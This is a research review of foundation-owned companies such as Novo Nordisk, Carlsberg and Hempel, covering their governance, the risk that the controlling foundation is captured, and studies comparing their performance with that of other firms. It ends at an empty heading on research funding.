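# What foundation-owned firms show about keeping a nonprofit owner independent

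## What a controlling foundation is and who might capture it

A controlling foundation is a nonprofit body, without owners or members, that holds most of the votes in a company. Researchers also call it an enterprise foundation or an industrial foundation. The company is usually an ordinary business that competes with companies that have ordinary shareholders. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) list as examples the brewer Carlsberg, the insulin maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group A.P. Møller-Maersk, Bosch, Rolex, Hershey and India's Tata group. They exclude the much larger number of corporate foundations that give money away on a company's behalf, because the company controls those foundations.

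Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out its directors or sell to someone who will, and they have reason to, because the profit is theirs. A foundation has no such owners. Its directors are bound by a founding document, often written by someone who died long ago, and overseen by a public supervisor with limited powers. Whether the foundation follows that document therefore depends a good deal on who joins its board and who influences the board's decisions.

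### How common the form is

Controlling foundations are rare worldwide. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen, 2026), a Danish review of the research, very roughly estimates that there are 2,500 foundations and 4,300 independent companies. Germany and the Netherlands have far more of them than Denmark, but no other country is known to have as many large ones. Foundation-owned firms make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market. Thomsen and Kavadis put the share at about 30% in Austria, 20% in Sweden, 15% in the Netherlands, 10% in Norway, and 5% in India and Switzerland.

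Denmark has more than 1,300 registered enterprise foundations, but by Thomsen's count perhaps 400 to 500 of them own companies, and about 100 large ones account for over 95% of the economic activity. Many of the others hold property or run small institutions such as seamen's homes. So evidence about "Danish foundations" is in practice evidence about a hundred or so owners.

Foundation-controlled companies account for a large share of the Danish economy. *Erhvervsdrivende fonde og deres betydning for Danmark* (Rasmussen 2026) counts 1,310 of them in 2023. They were 0.3% of private companies, but they produced 18% of private-sector value added, 14% of turnover and 24% of exports, and employed 9% of the workforce. The 20 largest produced 88% of the group's value added. *Erhvervsdrivende fonde i Danmark* (Månsson 2021), an analysis for Statistics Denmark, put the group's share of value added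 at 13% for 2019. Some of the rise may come from Rasmussen's wider definition, which traces ownership through four tiers of companies rather than Månsson's three.

Tax explains part of the Danish concentration. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that until 1987, founders who gave shares to a foundation avoided inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes on the gift. In the United States, by contrast, a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares, and the trust that controls Hershey is one of the few controlling foundations left. Even where the law is favorable, founders have to give away most of their fortune, which may disappoint their children.

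### How a founder hands over a company

The founder, usually late in life, sets up a foundation and gives it enough shares to control the company. Under Danish law, neither the founder nor the heirs can take the shares back, and nobody can inherit them or divide them up later.

The charter is the founding document that sets the foundation's purposes and how directors join its board. Many charters rank two purposes. Hempel, a Danish maker of coatings, is a typical case. According to the Hempel Foundation's *Active Ownership of Hempel Group*, the foundation's task is to protect and strengthen the finances on which the "continued existence and development" of the Hempel businesses depend. Charity comes second, as the charter text that Hansmann and Thomsen reproduce provides for gifts to cultural, social, scientific and other causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". The foundation's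 *Governance* page says the board must also consider the group's financial strength when deciding how much to give.

Some other charters add a third purpose, which is to support the founder's descendants. Danish law does not require controlling foundations to give anything to charity, although nearly all of them have some charitable purpose. A foundation needs the consent of the Danish Business Authority, which supervises these foundations, to change its purpose.

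The founder picks the first foundation board. After that, board members generally choose their own successors, and no one else can vote them out. Some charters, however, reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder or let an outside body fill one, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no shares or options in the company. Hansmann and Thomsen found that where the company is listed on a stock exchange, foundation directors earn about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. The average age of foundation directors is 64, so a seat is usually the last stage of a career.

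The company has its own board. The foundation votes at the general meeting that elects the company's directors, and those directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In principle, this puts both the foundation's board and the company's board between the founder's wishes and the people who run the business.

Sometimes a foundation controls a company through a holding company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, which holds the controlling shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and in Novonesis, a producer of enzymes and microbes. Novo Holdings nominates two members for each company's board on the foundation's behalf, an arrangement it describes in *The Novo Group* as "a clear arm's length structure". It also manages a separate portfolio of investments.

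The layers separate the functions, but the same person can serve in more than one layer. At the end of 2025, after a dispute over Novo Nordisk's board, Lars Rebien Sørensen chaired both the company and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The chief executive of Novo Holdings was also a Novo Nordisk director.

### Control with a quarter of the capital

A foundation can control a company without owning most of it. By issuing two classes of share, a company can separate voting rights, the power to elect the board, from cash-flow rights, the claim on dividends. Novo Nordisk has unlisted A shares, all owned by Novo Holdings, and B shares that trade in Copenhagen and New York. An A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same nominal value, but in practice both receive the same dividend.

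Let *a* be the fraction of the company's capital that consists of A shares, and *s* the fraction of all capital that the foundation holds, counting both classes. Give each B share one vote and each A share ten. The votes in the whole company are then proportional to

10*a* + (1 − *a*) = 9*a* + 1.

The foundation has ten votes for each of its A shares and one for each of its B shares, which comes to

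10*a* + (*s* − *a*) = 9*a* + *s*.

Its share of the votes is therefore (9*a* + *s*) / (9*a* + 1).

The holdings come from Novo Nordisk's *Annual Report 2025*. A shares make up DKK 107.5 million of a nominal capital of DKK 446.5 million, so *a* is 0.241. Novo Holdings owns DKK 125.2 million in total, so *s* is 0.2805. The formula gives 2.447 / 3.167, or 77.3% of the votes, which matches the figure in Novo Holdings' *Fact Sheet*. Nearly all of these votes come from the A shares, which alone carry 76% of all votes.

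If each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one, a foundation that holds every A share and no B shares has half the votes when the A shares make up one eleventh of the capital, about 9%. A company can therefore raise a great deal of money from outside investors before its foundation comes close to losing control.

The foundation can elect Novo Nordisk's directors by simple majority, but it needs other shareholders' support to amend the company's articles unless turnout is very low. An amendment requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, and the foundation holds only 28% of the capital. It also receives only 28% of the dividends. The other 72% goes to investors who cannot outvote it and have good reason to seek other kinds of influence.

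### Capture and its four possible agents

A foundation is captured when its board uses its control to serve managers, a family, investors or its own members instead of the charter's purposes. Because this definition depends on the charter, a foundation that pays the founder's grandchildren is not captured if the charter provides for them. A foundation that gives little to charity may be following a charter like Hempel's exactly. The definition also does not depend on whether the charter's purposes are good.

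**Managers** are the obvious candidates to capture a foundation. They know the business better than a part-time foundation board does, they control much of what the board hears, and they benefit from an owner that never sells and seldom dismisses anyone. In the Netherlands, as Hansmann and Thomsen note, foundations have often served to entrench managers from the outset. Most Danish foundations began as gifts from private owners, but managers can gradually come to control the board. This is hard to spot when the charter puts the company's continuation first, because loyalty to the company and deference to its managers can look the same for years.

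The **founding family** may hold seats on the foundation's board under the charter or by custom. Hansmann and Thomsen estimate that around half of Danish controlling foundations no longer have family members on the board, though many still do. A family with board seats can steer a company whose shares it has given away. It may also lawfully receive money from the foundation. Of the DKK 20.6 billion that Danish enterprise foundations granted in 2024, about DKK 1 billion went to non-charitable purposes, which Rasmussen takes to include company purposes, employees and founders' families.

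**Outside investors** cannot outvote a controlling foundation, so they have to exert influence through the company's managers or its need for capital. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, consider this the most important danger and argue that it is greatest where the mission conflicts with profit. They argue that legal reform should put independence from investors ahead of independence from founders and donors. Bringing in an investor does not by itself show that a foundation has been captured. The Hempel Foundation was the sole owner of its company from 1948 until 2024, when it brought in the investment firm CVC as a minority owner to speed up growth, and it remains the majority owner.

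The last group that might capture the foundation is its **trustees**, the members of its board. They could pay themselves too much, or steer contracts to businesses in which they have a stake. They could also do very little, which costs the charity money without enriching anyone. Thomsen and Kavadis call passivity and self-dealing a latent risk of self-appointing boards. In Denmark, few cases of self-dealing have come to light, though Hansmann and Thomsen concede that data are scarce. Danish foundations must disclose transactions that involve a conflict of interest in their audited accounts. The concern also comes up in Danish politics, and Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer, says it is legitimate to ask whether power is concentrated in too few self-appointing boards.

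Nobody can observe a board's motives directly, so researchers, courts and journalists have to infer them from a few outward signs, most of which also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What would suggest capture | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Managers, relatives or investors in effect fill the seats | The founder reserved those seats in the charter |
| Board overlap: the share of foundation directors who also sit on the company's board | The same people make decisions and then review them | Directors with seats on both boards understand the business better |
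| Dismissal of chief executives | Years of poor results without a change at the top | The board is waiting for a long investment to pay off |
| Trustees' pay and self-dealing | Fees well above those of similar boards, or contracts with trustees' own firms | An unusually heavy workload could justify high fees, but hardly the contracts |
| Payouts | Money stays in the company, or goes to insiders, while the charitable purpose goes short | The charter ranks the company's strength above grants |
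| Response to a bid for the company | The board refuses a very good price to protect its own position, or sells against the charter to please investors | The charter forbids a sale, or leaves the choice to the board |

The response to a bid is the easiest of these to misread. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to part with its A shares, so a refusal to sell them would not show whose interests the board was serving. Refusals and sales are informative mainly where the board had a real choice. Board overlap is also ambiguous, because a foundation with no one on the company's board may be independent of management but know little about what management is doing.

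People who design the structure of AI developers look to foundation-owned firms because some have long combined nonprofit control with large outside investment. The OpenAI Foundation is in roughly the same position. According to the philanthropy site HistPhil (2025), it controls the $500 billion OpenAI Group, holds about $130 billion of the equity and has the same directors as the company. Eldar and Orberg, however, distinguish Novo Nordisk's income-generating model, in which the company earns money for the nonprofit to spend on its mission, from OpenAI's socially oriented model, in which the company's own conduct has to carry out the mission.

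## What theory predicts about owners whom nobody can remove

Economists who study corporate governance usually start with the conflict of interest between a company's owners and the managers who run it for them. The managers can gain from decisions that cost the owners money. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists self-dealing, low effort, perks and excessive growth or diversification as examples. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and most remedies depend on owners who have both the power and a reason to restrain managers. A foundation's directors have the power, but economists disagree about whether they have a reason to use it.

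### The pessimistic argument

Supervising managers takes time, and dismissing one can lead to an ugly fight. Suppose that replacing a weak chief executive would add DKK 100 million to a company's value. An investor with a tenth of the shares would gain DKK 10 million, which is worth some trouble. A foundation director, who receives a fixed fee and owns no shares, would gain nothing, because the money would belong to the foundation and its directors are not allowed to keep it.

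A foundation director who neglects this work also doesn't risk being voted out by shareholders or replaced by a bidder who buys the company cheaply. In an ordinary company, a large investor can put pressure on managers by threatening to sell its shares, but many foundations can't do this because their charters forbid them to sell.

Hansmann and Thomsen consider what else might hold foundation directors to account and find little. Lenders watch companies that owe them money, but foundation-owned firms borrow less than other firms. A young director might work hard to earn a better job, but most foundation directors are near the end of their careers. The Danish supervisor can replace directors for gross violations, but not for running a company badly, and private parties generally have no right to sue over mismanagement. Competition still applies some pressure, because a company that wastes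 money will struggle to match its rivals' prices, but a foundation that needs little income can tolerate poor returns for longer than most investors would.

Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, turn this reasoning into four predictions:

- Foundation-owned firms should be less profitable and less valuable than similar firms.
- Firms under charitable foundations should do worse than firms under family foundations, because relatives who live off the dividends have a reason to watch the company.
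- Foundation-owned firms with listed shares should do better than unlisted ones, because outside shareholders keep an eye on them.
- When a foundation-owned firm announces an acquisition, its share price should do worse than those of other buyers, because managers without a watchful owner tend to buy companies for the sake of size.

The pessimists draw on Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, who were less pessimistic themselves. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), they set out to explain how organizations survive when the people who make important decisions bear little of the financial result. Fama and Jensen's solution, as Hansmann and Thomsen describe it, is for managers to propose decisions and carry them out while a separate board approves the proposals and checks the results. Fama and Jensen thought this could work in nonprofits too. A foundation-owned firm has two boards, so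 it can have this separation twice, but not if the same people sit on both boards or the foundation's directors approve whatever reaches them.

Fama and Jensen also assume that competition eliminates forms of organization that cost too much. By that standard, the long survival of many foundation-owned firms is evidence in their favor. It is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary company, though, because no bidder can take over a foundation-owned firm that has become inefficient.

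### Why directors might do the job anyway

Hansmann's 1980 theory of nonprofits begins with customers who cannot judge what they are paying for. A family choosing a nursing home, for example, sees little of the care, so a for-profit home could skimp and keep the savings. A nonprofit is bound by the non-distribution constraint, which bars those who control it from paying its surplus to themselves. This gives them much less reason to skimp, but also much less reason to keep costs down, so the theory predicts that a nonprofit owner will be more trustworthy and less efficient.

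Customers can judge beer for themselves, so their ignorance cannot explain why a foundation owns Carlsberg. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the nondistribution constraint protects the founder, who will be dead when the directors make their decisions. Eldar and Orberg think it reassures the foundation's donors that the income will go to charity. On either view, the constraint deters trustees from enriching themselves but not from being idle. It also doesn't cover the company's managers, who work for an ordinary business that can pay them bonuses.

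Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a reason why fixed fees might be an advantage. Only some of a director's tasks have results that can be readily measured. This year's profit is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether a research program will pay off in fifteen years. A bonus tied to profit would draw the director's attention away from the research. If directors already want to do the whole job reasonably well, a flat fee doesn't interfere with that motivation. But the argument depends on that motivation, which a flat fee won't create in a director who lacks it. Hansmann and Thomsen also point out that we can't infer how good a director's judgment is from the absence of incentives.

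Milgrom and John Roberts studied how managers influence the information that reaches a board. Managers who want money for a project spend time lobbying for it and present the facts that help their case. A board that keeps some distance from managers is harder to lobby and may be less prone to groupthink. Hansmann and Thomsen cite a study of multinational companies by Carlin, Charlton and Mayer, which found that subsidiaries earned better returns on their investments when they were farther from the parent and when outsiders held more of their shares. This support is only indirect, because the parents were companies, and a foundation's part-time directors may need more contact with the business to understand it.

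These arguments mostly explain why a willing director might do well. Hansmann and Thomsen also try to explain why directors are willing. They noticed that foundation directors often describe their role in the words of the founder's charter, and suggest that directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs. They call such directors "virtual owners". They draw on identity economics, in which George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue that people can take on an organization's goals as their own. A separate foundation board, with its own office and staff, should strengthen this feeling by putting directors in an owner's position. A charitable purpose could help too. Hansmann and Thomsen cite an experiment in which people shirked less when the person they worked for gave the income to charity instead of spending it.

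Hansmann and Thomsen point to Danish banks as early evidence. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become companies controlled by foundations, so these foundations had no admired entrepreneur behind them. Of the 17 associations that converted, six survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for failing to rein in risky lending. This is weak support for the theory because the associations had performed poorly for a long time before they converted, and the period ended in a financial crisis. Hansmann and Thomsen's main test compares industrial foundations with one another, and they concede that it cannot clearly separate the effect of loyalty to the founder from that of simple independence from managers.

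Under virtual ownership, a director who feels like the founder's heir may supervise the company well but also be too attached to it. That attachment suits a charter like Hempel's, which puts the company first. Where the charter puts charity first, the same attachment could lead the board to keep money in the company that should go to grants, or to keep a business it should sell.

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2026), an essay by Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, extends the argument from the foundation's board to the whole firm. They propose that a shared purpose can replace supervision by shareholders, because it restrains managers and motivates employees. Eldar and Orberg object that many foundation-owned firms have no special purpose. They doubt that Carlsberg or IKEA holds itself to higher environmental or labor standards than Heineken or Target, and think the foundations behind them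 mainly want the money.

### Two models and the drift each invites

So far, we have judged supervision by whether the company is profitable. Eldar and Orberg say this test is right for the income-generating model but not for the socially oriented one.

Some charities keep most of their wealth in one company because their charters name the company and leave them no choice. Eldar and Orberg argue that the others forgo spreading their risk because they want an income they can control. In a recession, a foundation with a diversified portfolio has to accept whatever dividends it receives, while one that controls a brewer or a drug company with strong patents can vote itself a dividend.

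In the income-generating model, money may never reach the people it is meant for. The company may keep its profits to grow, or the foundation may collect dividends and hoard them. Either can be sensible for a time, since a larger company may support larger grants later, so mission drift is hard to prove in any single year. Eldar and Orberg count repeated failure to distribute anything as drift.

Greyston Bakery, a socially oriented company in the United States, hires people without interviews or background checks, and its nonprofit owner is there to keep it doing so. Such an owner does not need a share of the profits. At Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, a nonprofit holds a single "golden share" that lets it veto changes to the company's ethical commitments. Drift here means pursuing profit and neglecting the mission. For instance, a lender set up to serve poor borrowers may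 gradually move to richer ones. When the mission is a general public benefit, such as a cleaner environment, it may be hard to tell whether the company has drifted.

The two models also differ in what a sale would mean. The Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity founded in 1936, originally owned the drug company Wellcome. By the 1980s and 1990s, the company needed to reinvest in research and compete abroad, while the trust needed steady income for its grants and had all its assets in one business. The trustees decided that a diversified portfolio would serve the charity better and sold the trust's remaining shares to Glaxo in March 1995. The trust is now one of Europe's largest nonprofits.

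The Wellcome trustees could give up control of the company without giving up their mission, because the mission never depended on who made the drugs. Greyston's owner could not do the same, because selling the bakery to an ordinary buyer would leave it with money but no way to protect the hiring policy. When an owner holds a company for income, the option to sell may even help it supervise managers, who have more reason to perform if they know the owner can leave. Trustees who saw themselves chiefly as guardians of the founder's company would have found the Wellcome decision much harder.

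### Are investors more dangerous than founders?

American law focuses most on donors who use a foundation to keep control of a business. Eldar and Orberg argue for worrying about investors instead, because investors and donors have different motives. A donor with no shares in the company presumably wants the nonprofit to use the gift well, while an outside investor wants a return and may get it at the mission's expense.

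Eldar and Orberg describe two ways an investor who cannot outvote the nonprofit might still influence it. First, the investor can donate to the nonprofit and expect it to manage the company in the investor's interest. A 1965 US Treasury report described the conflict that arises when a donor also owns shares in the company. If the company is in trouble, the foundation may need to sell its stake quickly, but the sale could lower the value of the donor's own shares. Second, an investor who can withhold capital the company needs has influence even without making a gift or holding a seat on any board. Their main example is Microsoft's position at OpenAI before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

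Eldar and Orberg's own evidence shows that foundations can drift from their purposes without pressure from investors. In a Danish government survey from 1982, 64.4% of enterprise foundations distributed nothing that year, and the foundations put 78% of their income into reserves. Investors are unlikely to explain most of this, since even among the 110 large foundation-owned firms that Hansmann and Thomsen studied two decades later, only 17 had listed shares. In a case that reached the Danish regulator, a foundation owned every share of its company, yet the company paid out 6% of its surplus, and only half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. Eldar and Orberg also link many failures to distribute money to self-dealing in foundations run by donors' relatives and associates, even though they ask lawmakers to worry less about self-dealing.

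They answer that the law has since dealt with these abuses by requiring reasonable distributions and restricting deals with insiders. They add that the evidence behind the 1965 report was largely anecdotal, and that German and Swiss foundations seem to work well without rules on independence from the founder. This defense is reasonable, but it limits the claim that founders matter less than investors to places where a regulator already enforces rules against founders' abuses.

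Financial results are only limited evidence because they don't measure whether a foundation kept to its charter. Schröder and Thomsen compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned firms of similar size and industry, and found that the listed ones had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower and invested less. They suggest that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings. That fits the worry about investors, although investors who had captured a company would presumably want it to make more money. Schröder and Thomsen also found higher profit margins under charitable foundations than under family foundations. Both results contradict the agency predictions.

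Hansmann and Thomsen think outside shareholders may help, since they can complain about poor results and their trading produces a public share price. This view conflicts with Eldar and Orberg's less than it seems to, because Eldar and Orberg's warning applies mainly to socially oriented firms. They consider the risk fairly low in income-generating firms, where the foundation and the investors both want profit and may differ only over when to pay it out. Most of the long record of foundation ownership comes from income-generating firms such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, so it provides little evidence about the danger where Eldar and Orberg think it is greatest.

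Their proposed remedy is to keep anyone with a financial stake in the company off the nonprofit's board. That would make it harder to buy influence with gifts, but it would not reduce the company's need for capital, and they concede that formal independence may not be enough in a socially oriented firm. The proposal also depends on what counts as a financial stake. A founder who still runs the company may own no shares and yet have a salary and a reputation that depend on its growth.

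### What each theory says we should observe

| Theory | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency theory | Low profits, poor acquisitions and weak chief executives who keep their jobs | Foundation-owned firms that match similar firms for decades |
| Non-distribution constraint | Little self-dealing by trustees, but loose control of costs | Trustees who regularly enrich themselves despite the rule |
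| Fixed pay protects unmeasured tasks | More patient spending on research and other slow investments | Directors who neglect the long term even though no bonus distracts them |
| Managers lobby the board | Better results where the foundation keeps its distance from management | Better results where the same people sit on both boards |
| Virtual ownership | Better results where directors have a distinct owner's role and a founder to look back to | No difference between foundations that founders set up and those that a law created |
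| Investor influence | Quarrels over dividends in income-generating firms; missions that give way in socially oriented firms when they need capital | Missions that survive heavy dependence on investors |

Some findings fit several rows. In research on long-term ownership, Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies, borrow less and survive longer. Patient owners would produce this pattern, but so would inattentive owners of a business that happened to be sound. A low rate of dismissals therefore doesn't show which kind of owner a company has. It would be more useful to know whether chief executives lose their jobs after several bad years, and how long the foundation waits before it intervenes.

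## Foundation-owned firms compared with other firms

If the pessimists are right, foundation-owned firms should earn less than similar firms with ordinary owners. Economists have tested this since the 1990s, mainly in Denmark and Germany. By Thomsen's count of Google Scholar references, though, there is less than 1% as much research on enterprise foundations as on other owners, such as families or institutional investors.

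Most studies compare firms by return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of a company's total assets. For listed companies, researchers can also use Tobin's q, which is the sum of a company's stock market value and debt, divided by its total assets. A high q means that investors value the business well above the value recorded in its accounts.

### Profitability, growth and risk

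Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviews the older studies. These include three Danish studies (Thomsen 1996, Thomsen and Rose 2004, and Børsting and colleagues 2014), a German one (Herrmann and Franke 2002) and a Swedish one (Dzansi 2011). Three other papers report their results in more detail. Thomsen and Hansmann (2013), in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies*, covered the Nordic countries. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, used a much larger German sample than Herrmann and Franke had, and Schröder and Thomsen studied listed firms from more than 40 countries.

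| Study | Firms and period | Result for foundation-owned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Thomsen 1996 | The 300 largest non-financial Danish companies, 1982–1992 | No significant difference in return on assets or sales growth; steadier earnings |
| Herrmann and Franke 2002 | A small German sample against listed firms, 1990–1992 | Slightly higher return on assets, but no difference after statistical controls |
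| Thomsen and Rose 2004 | 171 firms listed in Copenhagen, 20 of them foundation-owned, 1996–1999 | Similar share returns, accounting returns and Tobin's q |
| Dzansi 2011 | 26 listed Swedish firms in which foundations held over 20% | Investments added more market value than in firms with dispersed owners, and about as much as in firms with other large owners |
| Thomsen and Hansmann | 113 mostly unlisted Danish firms, plus some Swedish ones, against listed Nordic firms, 1995–2009 | Higher or lower return on assets, depending on the comparison; slower growth and less risk |
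| Børsting and colleagues 2014 | All Danish foundation-owned firms, 2000–2012 | Lower return on assets overall, but higher among large firms |
| Draheim and Franke | 164 German firms against 757 of similar size and industry, 2003–2012 | Median return on assets of 6.7% against 7.5%; less risk |
| Schröder and Thomsen | 296 listed firms, 97 of them foundation-owned, 2001–2020 | Return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher; Tobin's q about 0.5 higher |

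In Thomsen and Hansmann's data, whether foundation-owned firms were more profitable than other firms depends on which firms are compared. Across all the data, foundation-owned firms had an average return on assets of 6.2%, against 2.4% for the others. But some very large losses lowered the other group's average, and the median foundation-owned firm did slightly worse than the median firm in that group. When Thomsen and Hansmann paired each foundation-owned firm with the firm closest in size in its industry, the foundation-owned firms did worse on average, at 5.7% against 8.3%. When they paired only listed firms, the foundation-owned firms did better, at 10.2% against 6.6%. After they controlled for size, debt, industry and year, the deficit in the first set of pairs disappeared and a weak advantage among listed firms remained.

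Some of the pairs were poorly matched. Carlsberg's partner was a much smaller Finnish brewery, and Thomsen and Hansmann found no convincing match for Novo Nordisk or A.P. Møller-Maersk. The strong result for listed firms also fits badly with Schröder and Thomsen's later finding that listed foundation-owned firms earn less than unlisted ones.

How well foundation-owned firms do against other firms seems to depend on the industry. Among the listed pairs, foundation-owned firms earned 11.0% and their counterparts 5.5% in industries that do research and development, but 7.4% and 9.5% in industries that do none. Schröder and Thomsen likewise found a larger advantage in the life sciences. We would expect this if patient owners are good at backing slow research, but a few very successful drug companies could produce the same pattern.

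Foundation-owned firms grow more slowly and take less risk than other firms, and these differences appear more consistently than any difference in profit. Thomsen and Hansmann found that sales grew by 6.2% a year at foundation-owned firms, against 12.2% at the firms they paired them with. Børsting and colleagues, who studied all Danish foundation-owned firms, found growth of 4.8%, against 6.7% at other firms. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found that return on assets varied less from year to year at foundation-owned firms. When they divided each firm's return above the safe interest rate by this variability, the two groups scored almost the same, 1.06 against 1.09. On this measure, the German foundation-owned firms earned slightly less because they took less risk.

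Schröder and Thomsen also tested the prediction that managers without a watchful owner make bad acquisitions. In the eleven days around an announcement, shares in foundation-owned buyers beat the market by 1.4% on average, against 0.7% for other buyers. They measured every company against an American share index, so the test is rough for firms that trade elsewhere. Still, neither this result nor the slow growth of foundation-owned firms supports the idea that unsupervised managers build empires.

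### Why the averages may flatter foundations

Founders rarely give a failing company to a foundation, so foundation-owned firms may do well because they were good companies to begin with. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample have held their shares for 44 years on average, and that no founder can see that far ahead. They also found that firms whose foundations took over more than 45 years ago do better than firms whose foundations took over more recently. But their sample starts in 2001, so it excludes any foundation whose company failed in the 1970s, and leaving out such failures tends to make the older group look better.

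A better test is to follow companies as they change owners. In a 2015 working paper, Kuhn and Thomsen compared Danish firms that moved to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not. According to Thomsen's 2018 review, they found no significant effect on performance. Few firms make this change, so Kuhn and Thomsen could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that foundations mostly inherit good companies and keep them about as good as they were.

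The review also covers a study by Achleitner and colleagues of share prices in Germany. Prices rose after 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake, and did not fall significantly after 30 announcements that one was increasing it. Investors may have expected better management once the foundation had less control, or hoped for a takeover bid.

Takeovers also distort the comparison group. A buyer may take a successful conventional company off the stock exchange, while a foundation-owned firm usually stays listed. Over time, this removes some of the strongest conventional firms from the sample and makes foundation-owned firms look better by comparison. Leaving out bankrupt firms has the opposite effect. Draheim and Franke's sample contained only solvent firms, and they argue that including bankrupt ones would have made foundations look better, because conventional firms are younger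 and carry more debt.

A shortage of capital can also make a company look more profitable by limiting it to its best projects. Suppose a company has three possible projects, each costing DKK 100 million, with yearly returns of 20%, 15% and 10%, and that capital costs 8%. If the company can raise enough money for all three, it will earn DKK 45 million a year, an average return of 15%. If it can afford only the best one, its return will be 20%, but it will earn only DKK 20 million and give up two projects that would have returned more than their capital cost. Foundations may put their companies in this position by refusing to dilute their control.

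Thomsen and Hansmann looked for signs that scarce capital explained the high returns. If it did, firms with little equity should have had the highest returns. Among listed firms, they found the reverse. Foundation-owned firms with plenty of equity earned 14.4%, against 5.5% for similar firms, while those with less equity had no significant advantage. This is evidence against the capital explanation, but not strong evidence, because a very profitable firm builds up equity by keeping its profits.

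The averages also combine large and small firms, which perform differently. Børsting and colleagues found that large Danish foundation-owned firms had a higher return on assets than other large firms, while small ones did worse than other small firms. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found the lowest returns among the smallest foundation-owned firms. They suggest that small foundations may have boards of local dignitaries with little business experience and little or no pay. Familiar examples such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are large, so they give too favorable a picture of foundation-owned firms in general.

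### Survival, employees and sustainability

A 2018 study of Danish firms by Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies survive longer. But measuring survival favors these companies, because many foundations are not allowed to sell them. A company that a competitor buys at a high price no longer exists independently, even if its shareholders are richer and its staff keep their jobs.

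The evidence on employees is favorable in Denmark and less clear elsewhere. In 2017, Børsting and Thomsen compared pay and job tenure using Danish registers. They found that foundation-owned firms paid higher wages, kept staff longer and had better reputations. Thomsen's 2026 review also includes a study by Conyon and colleagues, which found that after Denmark's 2002 parental leave reform, leave rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more in foundation-owned firms than in comparable family-owned ones. This design is stronger than most in the field because every firm faced the same legal change at the same time.

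Outside Denmark, however, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms spent less per employee than other firms, perhaps because people accept lower pay when the profits go to charity. Draheim and Franke found no difference in average pay in Germany, and no sign that foundation-owned firms were slower to dismiss people when sales fell. German foundation-owned firms did spend about 30% more on staff relative to revenue, which fits a preference for keeping work in-house.

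Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) also compares the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores of listed firms from 2003 to 2020. Ratings firms use these scores to grade companies on matters such as emissions and working conditions. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen puts the foundation-owned firms' advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. Foundation-owned firms kept up their ESG activities during the 2008 financial crisis and committed to larger emission cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In an earlier version of the study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, they had an advantage only over family firms and did no worse than investor-owned ones.

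In their *Response* to this work, Eldar and Orberg point out that the main sample had only 69 firms, many of them in rich European countries. The foundation-owned firms scored about 57 on average, while the world's leaders score above 75. Eldar and Orberg also suspect that companies get good scores because they are well run, whoever owns them. Their most serious objection is that the good conduct behind the scores need not come from a social purpose, since a company that expects to be around for a long time has financial reasons to treat its staff well and avoid scandals.

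### Foundations that protect managers

Dutch companies have used foundations to shield their managers from shareholders. Drawing on work by Roosenboom and van der Goot (2003) and by de Jong and colleagues (2007), Thomsen's 2018 review describes two arrangements. In the first, a foundation holds the votes attached to certain shares, while the public receives the income from them. In the second, the foundation has an option on preferred shares, which it can use during a takeover attempt to place them with friendly investors. In both cases, the company's managers control or at least influence the foundation, so they help choose the owner that is supposed to supervise them.

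At the retailer Royal Ahold, a foundation of the first kind controlled 63% of the votes, and Thomsen writes that this structure played a role in the company's accounting scandal. The Dutch arrangements show that a body with no owners and a majority of the votes can be useless as a check on managers, though one scandal isn't enough to judge how often such foundations do harm. Unlike most Danish foundations, the Dutch ones have votes without a matching claim on the profits, so no charity loses money when managers do badly.

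In Italy, after a 1990 law, more than 80 savings banks became companies whose shares went to new charitable foundations. Local authorities directly or indirectly elect most of these foundations' board members, and local politicians dominate the boards. The review reports that banks under these foundations have more bad loans and less capital than other banks. Schröder and Thomsen left out financial companies and foundations with links to government, so these cases do not affect their averages. Such exclusions are normal in this kind of research, but they remove a group of foundations with known problems of independence.

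The lack of owners alone does not explain the Italian results. Norway's savings banks also had no owners for a long time, and depositors and other groups elected their governing bodies. Bøhren and Josefsen found that these banks earned 0.88% on their assets between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32% for commercial banks with shareholders, largely because the savings banks were more cautious before and during a banking crisis.

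### Who pays for the research

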